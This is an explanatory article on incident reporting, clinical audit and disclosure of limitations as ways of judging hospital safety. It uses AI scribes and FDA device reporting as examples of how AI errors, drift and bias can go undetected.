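# Incident reporting, audit and disclosure of limitations as ways of assessing AI in high-stakes settings

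## What incident reports, audits and disclosures can show about a system in use

Incident reporting, audit and the disclosure of limitations are ways to judge the safety and quality of a service in use. Hospitals have relied on them for decades. Staff report what went wrong, auditors measure care against a standard, and the organisation tells patients or the public what failed or what it cannot do. Researchers and lawmakers have since applied all three to artificial intelligence (AI), in medicine and in other settings where a mistake can do serious damage.

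### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which a system or a course of care caused harm or could have caused it, such as a nurse handing a patient the wrong tablet. If the patient swallows the tablet and falls ill, the incident is also a harm event, which much of the medical literature calls an adverse event. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because someone caught the problem, for example when a nurse notices before giving a drug that the pharmacy sent the wrong one.

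Organisations define these terms differently. The glossary in *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), guidance from the World Health Organization, limits near misses to incidents that never reached the patient. *Patient Safety Definitions*, a briefing from the US Institute for Healthcare Improvement, does the same. If a patient recognises the wrong tablet and refuses it, the event is an incident but not a near miss under these definitions, and both under the wider definition above. The difference matters when comparing two hospitals' totals. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting. Nine gave no definition of what they were counting, and one covered four hospitals with four different terminologies.

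Clinical audit means measuring care against an explicit standard, acting on any shortfall and measuring again. A surgical ward might check what share of its patients received antibiotics in the hour before their operation, change its checklist, and repeat the check three months later. Disclosure of limitations means saying openly what failed or what a service cannot do. A hospital might tell a family that it gave their father ten times the intended dose, or warn local ambulance crews that it cannot treat major burns.

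### Where the methods came from

Hospitals took incident reporting from aviation. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential scheme that let pilots and air traffic controllers report errors and close calls without risking punishment. Many people think such schemes did a lot to make air travel safer, and health reformers assumed they would make health care safer too. Some hospitals already had their own reporting systems, but the systems became widespread after *To Err Is Human*, the US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical error. As Stavropoulou and colleagues recount, the British National Health Service (NHS) set up a national reporting system in 2003, Ireland followed in 2004, and Australia required a system in every public hospital by January 2005.

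*Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) traces audit to Florence Nightingale, who kept meticulous records of deaths among British soldiers in the Crimean War and documented a fall in mortality from 40% to 2% (a before-and-after figure with no comparison group). Early in the twentieth century, the American surgeon Ernest Codman argued that every hospital should follow each patient long enough to learn how the treatment turned out. He also published his own failures, under headings such as "Errors Due to Lack of Judgment", so he was a pioneer of disclosure as much as of audit. In Britain, audit spread piecemeal, often through groups of interested clinicians, until a series of scandals in the 1990s, including one over children's heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary. The NHS then introduced clinical governance, a framework that made setting and monitoring national standards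 part of an organisation's ordinary duties. National audits of cancer, diabetes and heart disease developed under this framework.

### Structure, process and outcome

Researchers still sort this evidence using terms from Avedis Donabedian, a physician who in 1966 reviewed the methods for judging medical care. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, later reprinted (Donabedian, 2005), he distinguished three things an assessor can look at.

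Structure is the setting in which care is given, including equipment, staff qualifications and the way the institution is organised. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the ratio of providers to patients as an example. Structure is easy to observe, but its link to good care is often unproven. Process is what clinicians do, such as taking a full history, ordering the right test or operating competently. Examining process can show whether staff practise medicine properly, provided that someone has first defined "properly". Outcome is what happens to patients, such as recovery, disability or death.

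Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of care, but he also explained why they are awkward to use. Factors other than medical care affect them, and some take decades to appear. Even a clearly bad result does not show which step produced it. The same treatment can also be good for one group and bad for another. Holding a dislocated hip in a fixed position was standard practice for white American patients, but it could cripple Navajo patients who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

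In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Donabedian's article, Berwick and Fox (2016) judge the article's concepts still central to measuring quality. But they think Donabedian could only glimpse how much good results depend on treating health care as one system.

Donabedian's categories can also be applied to the methods themselves, to separate three questions that discussions of safety tend to run together: whether a method finds problems, whether it changes practice (structure or process), and whether it reduces harm (outcomes). A yes to one is weak evidence for the next. Stavropoulou and colleagues used the categories this way and found some evidence of changed practice across the studies they reviewed, but little of better outcomes. Reports in a Swiss intensive care unit for newborns led to a standard prescription form and compulsory double-checking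 of certain drugs, but nobody evaluated whether the babies were any safer. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its reports to find the peak hours for violence and self-harm and rearranged its staffing, and reported incidents then fell over two years. The hospital measured that fall with the reporting system itself, so some of it could be a fall in reporting.

### What each method yields

Incident reports describe individual cases. A nurse who watched an infusion pump fail can describe what the display showed, who was distracted and what the label looked like, and much of that never enters a patient's chart. In one Australian intensive care unit that Stavropoulou and colleagues describe, equipment problems turned up only in the incident reports, while infections and unrelieved pain turned up only in the charts. Near misses are a large part of the appeal of incident reporting. According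 to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on improving hospital reporting, many near misses usually precede a serious harm event and share its causes, so a hospital can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

What reports do not yield is a rate. The number of reports that arrive is the product of three quantities:

reports received = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × capture rate

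Exposure is how much a service is used, measured in units such as patients treated or notes written. The capture rate is the share of incidents that are reported, and it is low in hospitals. If a ward files 20 reports in spring and 40 in autumn, it may have treated twice as many patients, become twice as dangerous, or persuaded its staff to report incidents twice as often. The count fits all three explanations equally well. AHRQ's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019) notes that, as a result, some institutions celebrate a rise in reports as a sign of openness, while others celebrate a fall as a sign of safety.

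Even a large number of incident reports cannot measure how safe a system is. Between October 2011 and March 2012, England's national reporting system received 612,414 reports, of which 5,235 concerned severe harm or death. Dividing either figure by the number of patients treated would show how often incidents were reported, not how often patients were harmed. *What to do With Healthcare Incident Reporting Systems* (Pham, Girard and Pronovost, 2013) lists the inability to measure safety first among the method's limits. The editorial *Incident reporting and patient safety* concludes that studying a few incidents thoroughly is probably worth more than skimming many.

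Audit yields a rate, because the auditor decides in advance which cases to examine and counts both passes and failures. The rate is always relative to a standard that somebody chose. Ivers and Foy quote a distinction between research, which looks for the right thing to do, and audit, which checks that people do it right. Where nobody yet knows the right thing to do, auditors have little to check against. Audit also covers only what auditors can measure, and it can lead staff to neglect whatever the audit leaves out. Researchers have run trials to test whether giving clinicians the results changes their behaviour.

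An audit depends on its records too. Donabedian worried that an assessor reading charts might be rating the chart rather than the care. He cited a hospital whose pathologist had reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65% of the tissue samples from a common gynaecological procedure. When the auditor Paul Lembcke had the evidence re-examined, the true figure was between 5 and 8%. An auditor who relied on the pathology reports would have judged most of those operations justified.

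When Codman listed an operation under lack of skill, he gave other surgeons a specific claim to examine and dispute. Similarly, if an organisation discloses that its service works well for adults but has not been tried on children, a hospital can avoid using it for children or run its own test. But the organisation chooses what to disclose, and a short list of known failures may mean either that the product is good or that nobody looked hard for failures. Someone with the access and means to check the disclosure therefore needs to do so.

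### The AI scribe, and what testing before use leaves open

An AI scribe is software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. It is a good test case because the task is familiar, the errors are easy to picture, and the clinician has a chance to catch them before they affect the patient.

Developers and researchers test AI scribes before wide use. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found that none was consistently free of errors; all six left something out at least once. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences of machine-written notes, in which about 1.5% contained hallucinations (statements the system made up) and about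 3.5% involved omissions. At that rate, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if the errors fell independently, and fewer would if they clustered. The figures also depend on how a study defines hallucinations. According to *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others add omissions and clinical inconsistencies.

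Even a careful test shows only how a system performs under the test's conditions, and clinics bring in patients, languages and specialties that the test did not cover. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a clinic working in Dutch, describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. An overall accuracy score is unlikely to have led anyone to expect these mistakes.

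On an intensive care round, several professionals discuss one patient, often quickly, and the note needs a different format from a clinic letter. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that a scribe's language model could handle such rounds after tailoring, but that different models gave different results from the same instructions. A hospital that moves a scribe to a new ward, or whose supplier changes the underlying model, cannot assume that earlier test results still apply.

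The number of errors in signed notes depends on how many the scribe makes and what share of them the clinician misses. Testing the software alone measures only the first. The share missed may well grow as the software improves, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. If a new version makes half as many errors but clinicians miss twice the share, just as many will remain in the record. *AI Scribes in Health Care*, an overview of the field, warns of automation bias and lists the effect on clinical outcomes among the major questions researchers have not examined.

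An incident report on a scribe would record which note went wrong, what it contained, who noticed, and what happened to the patient. In the cardiology clinic, a draft note once advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described past cancer treatment. The clinicians caught it, so it was a near miss. If they had signed the note and another doctor had acted on it and harmed the patient, it would have been a harm event. Staff accounts like this show what to look for, but not how often it happens. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies and blood pressure readings, and a fifth of those said they saw them frequently. These are shares of staff, so they don't show how many notes were wrong.

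An audit would measure what share of notes meet a stated standard. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* comes close to one. During two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, scoring each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. A sample of that size is large enough to detect common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 356 randomly chosen notes contained no case of some dangerous error, the error could still affect up to about 0.8% of all notes, or some 60 of the 7,545. Reviewers also need the recording or a fresh memory of the visit, since an omission leaves no trace in the note. The same project tracked how much of each draft the physicians edited, which is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because physicians may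 edit lightly when the draft is good or when they are tired. A fair audit would also apply the same review to notes clinicians write themselves, since those have omissions too.

For disclosure, the supplier would state which languages, accents and specialties it tested, where the scribe is known to fail, and when the model last changed. The model card, a format used by AI developers, covers some of this. The hospital would state what it tells patients about the software. The supplier's answers are hard to check. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in a single medical group, points out that the underlying models are proprietary and vary between products, so outsiders have to judge a scribe by its output. Clinicians in the study audited random notes of their own, so they were looking for errors they might themselves have missed the first time.

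## How hospital incident reporting works and how much harm it finds

When a nurse on a hospital ward in England reports a mistake, such as giving penicillin to a patient whose notes record an allergy to it, the report goes into a national database called the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE). LFPSE fully replaced an older system in mid-2024. According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication*, people recorded 829,300 events there between January and March 2026. About 97% were incidents, and the rest were risks, worrying outcomes and examples of good care. Several steps lie between a mistake and any change in how the ward works, and a report can stall at each of them.

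### One report, step by step

A nurse who sees a patient's rash must also connect it with the drug and decide that something went wrong before she recognises an incident. She could easily attribute the rash to a known side effect instead. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines an incident broadly, as anything unexpected or unintended, including a failure to act, that harmed a patient or could have done, so near misses count too.

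She then fills in a form in the hospital's own risk management software, which passes the record to LFPSE. Organisations without such software can use an online form, and so can patients and members of the public. Before the changeover, hospitals extracted their reports and uploaded them by hand. The typical report reached the national database 18 to 32 days after the incident, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*. The median delay is now zero days.

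Easier access has not brought in many reports from outside hospitals. In early 2026, only 573 of England's 6,235 general practices recorded any incidents. They recorded 1,554 in total, although far more people see a GP in a typical week than stay in hospital.

In *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals*, Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues reviewed 41 studies covering 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals in 17 countries. Where the studies gave the reporter's profession, nurses had filed 84% of the reports and physicians 5%. Drug errors were the most common type of incident. A missed diagnosis may be discovered only months later, in another clinic, and the doctor who missed it may never hear of it. Hazards in doctors' own work are therefore probably underrepresented in incident reports.

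The form also asks how much physical harm the patient suffered: none, low, moderate, severe or fatal. Staff must grade the harm that actually occurred, not what might have happened, so the same error can receive different grades depending largely on luck. If the nurse notices the allergy before giving the penicillin, the grade is none. If the patient takes it and gets a rash that clears up with a few days of tablets, the grade is low. If he collapses and needs immediate life-saving treatment, the grade is severe, even if he goes home well.

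Of the incidents with a harm grade in early 2026, 94% were low or no harm. Staff graded 4,126 as fatal and 3,611 as severe. Staff are supposed to choose "fatal" whenever a patient has died and the incident may have contributed, and they can revise the grade later. This helps explain why fatal grades outnumber severe ones, and it means the 4,126 are not a count of deaths that poor care caused.

Harm grades also depend on the system that collects them. After the move to LFPSE, the average number of incidents recorded as fatal rose from 558 to 1,273 a month, and the number recorded as severe rose from 642 to 1,199, while no-harm incidents rose by only 3%. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. It suggests, among other explanations, that hospitals used to check the grades before uploading them and that staff were unfamiliar with the new system.

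The hospital and the national team use the harm grades to decide which reports to read first, and the grade also affects whether the hospital owes the patient a formal explanation. If an incident involved no patient, such as an oxygen failure in an empty bay, the person reporting it states on the form whether it creates a risk of severe harm or death within the next two weeks. Sorting by actual harm puts near misses last, although the hospital can learn as much from the nurse who caught the penicillin in time as from the one who didn't.

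Hospitals that investigate an incident have traditionally used root cause analysis, in which a team reconstructs the sequence of events, interviews the people involved and asks what allowed each step to happen. In the penicillin case, the team might find that the allergy was on a paper chart while the prescription was on a computer, and that a temporary nurse had no login. Goekcimen and colleagues give the example of a forgotten insulin dose, which looks like inattention until analysis shows that a badly designed medication chart and the number of staff on duty may also have contributed. In the studies they reviewed, the most common contributing factor was "active failure", meaning something a health worker did or failed to do. This may be partly because the analyses stopped before finding what led to the failure.

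Critics of root cause analysis object that accidents seldom have a single root cause, and that a team looking for one tends to stop at the first satisfying answer. English hospitals now follow the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England published in 2022. They choose which incidents to investigate in full based largely on what they might learn, and no longer on the level of harm alone. Investigators study how tasks, equipment, staffing and surroundings combined to produce the incident.

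An investigation should lead to action, and some actions work much better than others. Safety specialists rank them by how far they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. An email reminding nurses to check for allergies is weak. Prescribing software that blocks the order is strong. Goekcimen and colleagues found 118 measures described in enough detail to rank:

| Strength | Share of the 118 measures | Example |
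|---|---|---|
| Strong | 27% | Scanning barcodes when giving drugs |
| Intermediate | 42% | Cards listing emergency and common drugs |
| Weak | 31% | A second nurse checking the settings of a pump |

These figures probably overstate how often hospitals act on incident reports, because only 15 of the 41 studies reported any corrective action, and researchers have more reason to report a fix than the lack of one. The review also cites a Finnish study of 16,019 reports, of which 2.7% led to a written recommendation for preventing a repeat.

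Finally, hospitals should tell staff what came of their reports. *Incident Reporting* (Nuckols, 2011) called for more attention to acting on reports and giving feedback. *Barriers and facilitators to improving patient safety learning systems* (Mahmoud, Thavorn and colleagues, 2023) supports this. It combined 22 interview-based and similar studies of hospital staff, with 781 participants, and found lack of feedback among the barriers. A nurse who has filed three reports and heard nothing has little reason to file a fourth, so poor feedback lowers the capture rate as well as the value of each report.

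### Just culture, confidentiality and legal privilege

Reporting a mistake can be risky for the person who made it. According to Nuckols, risk managers built the first American hospital reporting systems partly to identify injuries that might lead to lawsuits. Given that history, a nurse may see an incident form as evidence against her. Health Quality Ontario lists fear of blame and legal penalties among the common barriers to reporting in the literature, along with the belief that reporting does not improve safety.

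The usual remedy is a just culture, in which hospitals punish reckless conduct but not honest error. For example, a nurse who overlooked an allergy on a cluttered chart would get support, while one who read the warning and gave the drug anyway, without a clinical reason, would face discipline.

The difficult cases lie in between. A nurse may skip the barcode scan because the scanner rarely works and everyone on the ward skips it. She broke a rule, but disciplining her would not fix the scanner. Stavropoulou and colleagues describe how such workarounds become normal when staff are under pressure to work faster, and how they hide the underlying problem from managers. The nurse also has to decide whether to report before she knows whether her managers will discipline her, and a written promise of fairness won't help much if she has seen them break it.

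Hospitals can also protect the reporter's identity. An anonymous report carries no name, which prevents retaliation but also rules out follow-up questions. A confidential report includes the reporter's name, but only a small team can see it. Participants in the studies that Mahmoud and colleagues reviewed favoured anonymous reporting, in some cases to an independent body.

Legal privilege keeps certain material out of court. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, which collect and analyse reports from many providers. Hospitals can discuss their mistakes there with less fear that a claimant's lawyer will obtain the discussion. The protection covers the safety analysis but not the patient's medical record.

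The 2005 Act encourages hospitals to be candid with one another by protecting their reports to patient safety organizations, but this privilege also stops the government from checking how candid they are. When the inspector general of the US health department examined how often hospitals report harm to external bodies, his office had to leave out these protected reports.

Fear is only one reason staff don't report incidents. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted 375 barriers and enabling factors from the 22 studies they reviewed. The largest group, 98, concerned the process of reporting, including long forms, unnecessary questions and limited access to the system. Another 46 concerned training, 41 confidentiality and 28 a just and safe culture. These numbers show how often a factor came up, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. But they suggest that a hospital with a forgiving culture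 would still miss many incidents if its reporting form were hard to use.

### Learning and accountability pull apart

To learn from incidents, a hospital needs many frank reports in the reporters' own words, including reports of near misses. A regulator holding hospitals to account needs a complete list of the worst events and may attach penalties to them. If the same report serves both purposes, a nurse's frank description of her ward's failings can later count against her or the hospital, which gives her a reason to write less.

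Stavropoulou and colleagues cite research in which doctors, especially surgeons, saw incident reporting as managers intruding on their professional territory. Doctors were more willing to take part when their own department ran the system. The review also warns that legal threats are likely to make staff more defensive, and that defensive staff may conceal both the original error and their failure to report it.

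In England, NHS hospitals' contracts require them to connect to LFPSE, but recording an event is voluntary except when the record fulfils a legal duty to report a death or severe harm.

The United States relies more on separate, mandatory channels. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report certain events that harmed patients, usually the most serious. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, required hospitals to report certain infections and could cut a hospital's payments by 1% for not routinely doing so.

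Hospitals often failed to comply with external reporting requirements. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined 94 harm events that hospitals had already recorded internally. Fifteen met the criteria for external reporting, and hospitals had reported five of them. Hospitals had reported only one of the eight events that met state systems' criteria. The unreported events included two that caused permanent harm and two that contributed to deaths. In one of those deaths, the patient had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and hospital staff could not confirm whether anyone had told the state.

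The evidence points at least as much to confusion as to hospitals hiding harm when disclosure could hurt them. One hospital did not report a *C. difficile* gut infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the inspector general's reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. An earlier study of patients discharged in 2008 found that hospitals had reported only 3 of 293 harm events to the states, although 35 were reportable. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that in most of the missed cases, the hospital's own system had not identified the event. Still, the studies cannot rule out deliberate silence, because confusion is also a more comfortable explanation for a hospital to give a government inspector.

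### How much harm hospitals capture

To estimate a capture rate, researchers need a list of harm events from a source other than the reports. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has compiled such a list twice. Each time, its reviewers looked for harm in the medical records of a nationally representative sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in a particular month, then asked the hospitals what they had recorded about each event.

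The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), covered patients discharged in October 2008. Every hospital it examined had an incident reporting system, and administrators said they relied on it heavily, but the systems had captured only an estimated 14% of harm events. According to administrators, staff had not considered 61% of all harm events reportable, and another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

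The second study, published in 2025, followed 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events, and in 2023 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of these, and that the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured a further 16%. Hospitals had definitely captured the remaining 94 events, or 35%. If they had also captured every unclear event, the figure would be 51%.

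The fall from 86% missed to 49% missed may be a sign of improvement, as Maxwell reads it, but the two studies measured different things. The first counted an event as captured only if it was in an incident reporting system, while the second also counted other surveillance systems. Of the 94 captured events, hospitals had flagged 54% through a review of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. The 35% is therefore weak evidence of the share of events that nurses and doctors report, which may have barely changed since 2008.

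| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Where an event had to appear | An incident reporting system | An incident reporting system or another surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 captured events | 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information |
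| Led to change | 5 (policy changes) | 11 (safety improvements or process changes) |

The last two rows show that little of the harm led to any change. *Tracking Adverse Events* (Levy 2012) reports that 40 reported events in the earlier study led to 28 investigations and five policy changes. In the later study, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring.

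If those 48 are typical of all 94 captured events, the share of harm events that hospitals investigated rose only from about 10% in the first study to about 13% in the second, even though capture more than doubled. The additional surveillance may have mostly picked up events that staff already considered routine. The same calculation suggests that about 8% of harm events in the second study led to some improvement, while just under 2% in the first led to a policy change. These two figures are not comparable, because retraining staff is easier than changing a policy, and neither is precise with such small samples.

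Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) notes that hospitals were as likely to miss serious harm as temporary harm. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. Teaching hospitals missed more harm than other hospitals did, possibly because they provide more complex care.

Of the events that hospitals missed, 46% went unrecorded because staff did not consider them harm, and another 18% because recording them was not standard practice. Hospitals gave similar reasons for not investigating events they had captured: the harm was not preventable, it was a known complication, or staff had already found and fixed the cause. Some of these judgements are probably right, since the inspector general's reviewers thought that only 43% of the harm from October 2018 was preventable. But a hospital that treats bleeding after an operation as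 expected will not find out if one of its surgical teams has twice as much of it as the others.

The inspector general recommended that two federal agencies, AHRQ and the one that runs Medicare, lead work on common definitions of harm. Both agreed, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. The inspector general also recommended that hospital inspectors prioritise the Medicare rule that requires hospitals to track and analyse harm. The Medicare agency neither accepted nor rejected this recommendation, and the inspector general closed it as unimplemented in November 2025.

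Both capture rates have limits as estimates of what reporting finds. They cover Medicare patients, who are mostly older, and leave out near misses. They also leave out harm that medical records don't show, from both the numerator and the denominator, even if a nurse reported it. Hospitals answered the second survey about five years after the patients went home, which may partly explain why so many events remained unclear.

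### Why a safer hospital can file more reports

Two hypothetical hospitals treat the same number of similar patients. In the first, 1,000 harm events occur in a year and staff report 14% of them. In the second, 700 occur and staff report 35%.

First hospital: 1,000 × 0.14 = 140 reports

Second hospital: 700 × 0.35 = 245 reports

The second hospital has 30% fewer harm events but files 75% more reports, so a regulator that ranked the two by number of reports would send its inspectors to the safer one.

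Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the amount of care a hospital provides still does not show how safe it is. In early 2026, England's general hospital trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days (a bed day is one patient occupying a bed for one day). The trust with the highest rate is unlikely to have been nearly fourteen times as dangerous as the one with the lowest. NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and that a high rate may reflect an open culture.

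A hospital that knew its capture rate could estimate the number of harm events by dividing its number of reports by that rate. At a capture rate of 35%, 245 reports would mean 700 events. But if all the inspector general's unclear events are left unresolved, the rate for 2018 could be between 35% and 51%, so 245 reports could mean between 480 and 700 harm events. To estimate the capture rate, a hospital also needs a second method, such as reviewing a sample of medical records. That method already gives a direct estimate of harm, so the hospital no longer needs the number of reports.

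The same difficulty affects studies of ways to increase reporting. Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2012), in *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, searched for controlled or time-series studies of such interventions and found only four that qualified. One compared sites before and after a new reporting system and found a significant rise. Of the three that followed reporting over time, one found a significant improvement from nine months onwards, and two found none. Cochrane's summary of the review, *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, draws no conclusion for practice because the studies were so limited. Even a clear rise would have shown only that staff filed more reports, not that patients were safer.

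### Whether reports make care safer

Eight of the studies that Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed compared incident reporting with other ways of finding problems, such as reading medical charts, and gave no strong evidence that reporting performs better.

The other 35 studies looked at the effects of reporting on hospitals and patients. To judge whether hospitals had learned, the review distinguishes two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error but keeps its goals and policies, while in double-loop learning it also questions them. After the penicillin mistake, moving allergy warnings to the top of the chart would be single-loop learning. Asking why the ward routinely runs with temporary nurses who have no login, and changing how the hospital hires staff, would be double-loop learning.

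The review found some evidence of the first kind and hardly any of the second, and hospitals seldom changed the management decisions behind the errors. It also found little evidence of better outcomes for patients. Eight years later, Mahmoud and colleagues still knew of no published report showing that a reporting system had reduced harm events. Few researchers have measured harm independently before and after a hospital introduced reporting, and a hospital that already reports incidents has no easy comparison group, so these findings don't show that reporting fails.

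The time staff spend on reporting is easier to establish. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that the NHS system of the time took as much staff time as 1,184 employees working full time on incident forms. If most of those forms lead to nothing, that time could have been spent caring for patients.

Some safety researchers think hospitals misunderstood what reports were for. Carl Macrae, who has studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied aviation's collection of reports but neglected the investigation that made the reports useful. On this view, judging success by the number of reports is a mistake because it rewards hospitals for collecting more than they can examine. Kaveh Shojania, a physician and former editor of the journal *BMJ Quality & Safety*, was also modest about what reporting can do. He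 told PSNet, a patient safety website run by AHRQ, that the most plausible hope had been that hospitals would analyse certain types of incident and learn how to reduce future risks.

Defenders of reporting can accept nearly all of this. Pham and colleagues deny that reports can measure safety, but still value them for showing how and why an organisation harms its patients. Goekcimen and colleagues likewise say the strength of reports is that they reveal hazards nobody knew about. A thorough investigation of one penicillin error can show that the allergy record and the prescribing software are not connected, and the hospital can fix that without knowing how often such errors happen. On this account, a hospital should judge its reporting system more by the hazards it helps find and remove than by whether the total number of reports went up.

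Collecting reports in bulk can still help to find the few that deserve investigation. If a connector on a drip fails once a year in each hospital, every hospital may put it down to bad luck, but a national database can show the same failure in thirty places. Staff filing a report on LFPSE record whether a medicine, a device or an IT system was involved, partly so that regulators can pick out the reports that concern them. An AI tool would probably be recorded as a device or an IT system. But the 804,069 incidents from the first quarter of 2026 amount to nearly 9,000 a day, more than any team could read closely, so which reports are examined further depends heavily on the harm grade and the boxes that the reporter ticked.

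## Reports of AI errors in patient care

If an AI system misreads a scan or invents a line in a clinical note, the error can be reported through two channels that existed long before AI. Where the law treats the system as a medical device, the manufacturer may have to report the error to a regulator. The staff who used the system can also file an ordinary incident report with their hospital. In both cases, someone first has to recognise the error.

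### What the FDA requires companies and hospitals to report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale and then monitors them, which regulators call post-market surveillance. Part of this monitoring relies on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists different duties for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices:

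| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | To the manufacturer within 30 days |
| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days (to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty to report |

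Manufacturers have only five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

For AI, the most important reporting rules are those for malfunctions that are caught before they cause harm. Suppose a radiologist notices that her software has missed an obvious fracture, and she corrects the reading before anyone acts on it. Her hospital may tell the FDA or the manufacturer, but it doesn't have to. The manufacturer must report serious malfunctions it knows about, but it depends on customers to tell it about them voluntarily.

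For decades the FDA published these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 it launched a single platform for all the products it regulates, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. A June guide, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), describes the new system as MAUDE's replacement. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the system should give the public faster updates, better search tools and device reports going back to 1986, but the reporting duties stay the same.

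### AI problems that do not count as malfunctions

The FDA's reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. If an implant cracks, a surgeon can see that it failed. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that many problems with AI never show up as a failure in any one patient.

Suppose software puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software has not necessarily malfunctioned, since it left a 20% chance of no disease. But if it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the software is badly wrong, because about 80 should have had it. Each of the 70 healthy patients, taken alone, could still be one of the expected exceptions, so a doctor who sees two or three of them has nothing to report. Finding the error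 requires collecting the results for the whole group.

AI can also get worse without malfunctioning. In concept drift, the relationship between a system's inputs and what it predicts changes after training. For example, a hospital might use a triage tool tested on general admissions to manage the queue for intensive care, where the same symptoms can mean something different. In covariate shift, that relationship holds but the patients change, as when a company develops a diabetes product on obese younger men and then sells it to thinner older men. Either change may gradually reduce performance, and neither is a reportable event under the FDA's rules.

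Bias is hard to report for a similar reason. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer program that has learned to look for strong contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. It wrongly flags harmless moles far more often in paler patients. A single false alarm looks like an ordinary mistake, so the bias becomes visible only when someone compares patients who differ in skin colour but are otherwise alike.

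Some problems don't involve a wrong answer. If emergency doctors find a triage tool useless, they may ignore it. They are unlikely to call this a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA may never hear about the problem.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on significant changes to the training data or conditions of use, and check performance in different groups of patients. This would provide evidence that individual reports cannot. But a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about, and a hospital may start using a tool on a new group of patients without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues accept this limit and acknowledge that "substantial" changes would be hard to define.

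### What the device reports contain

Babic and colleagues also examined the reports that the FDA did receive, linking 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI.

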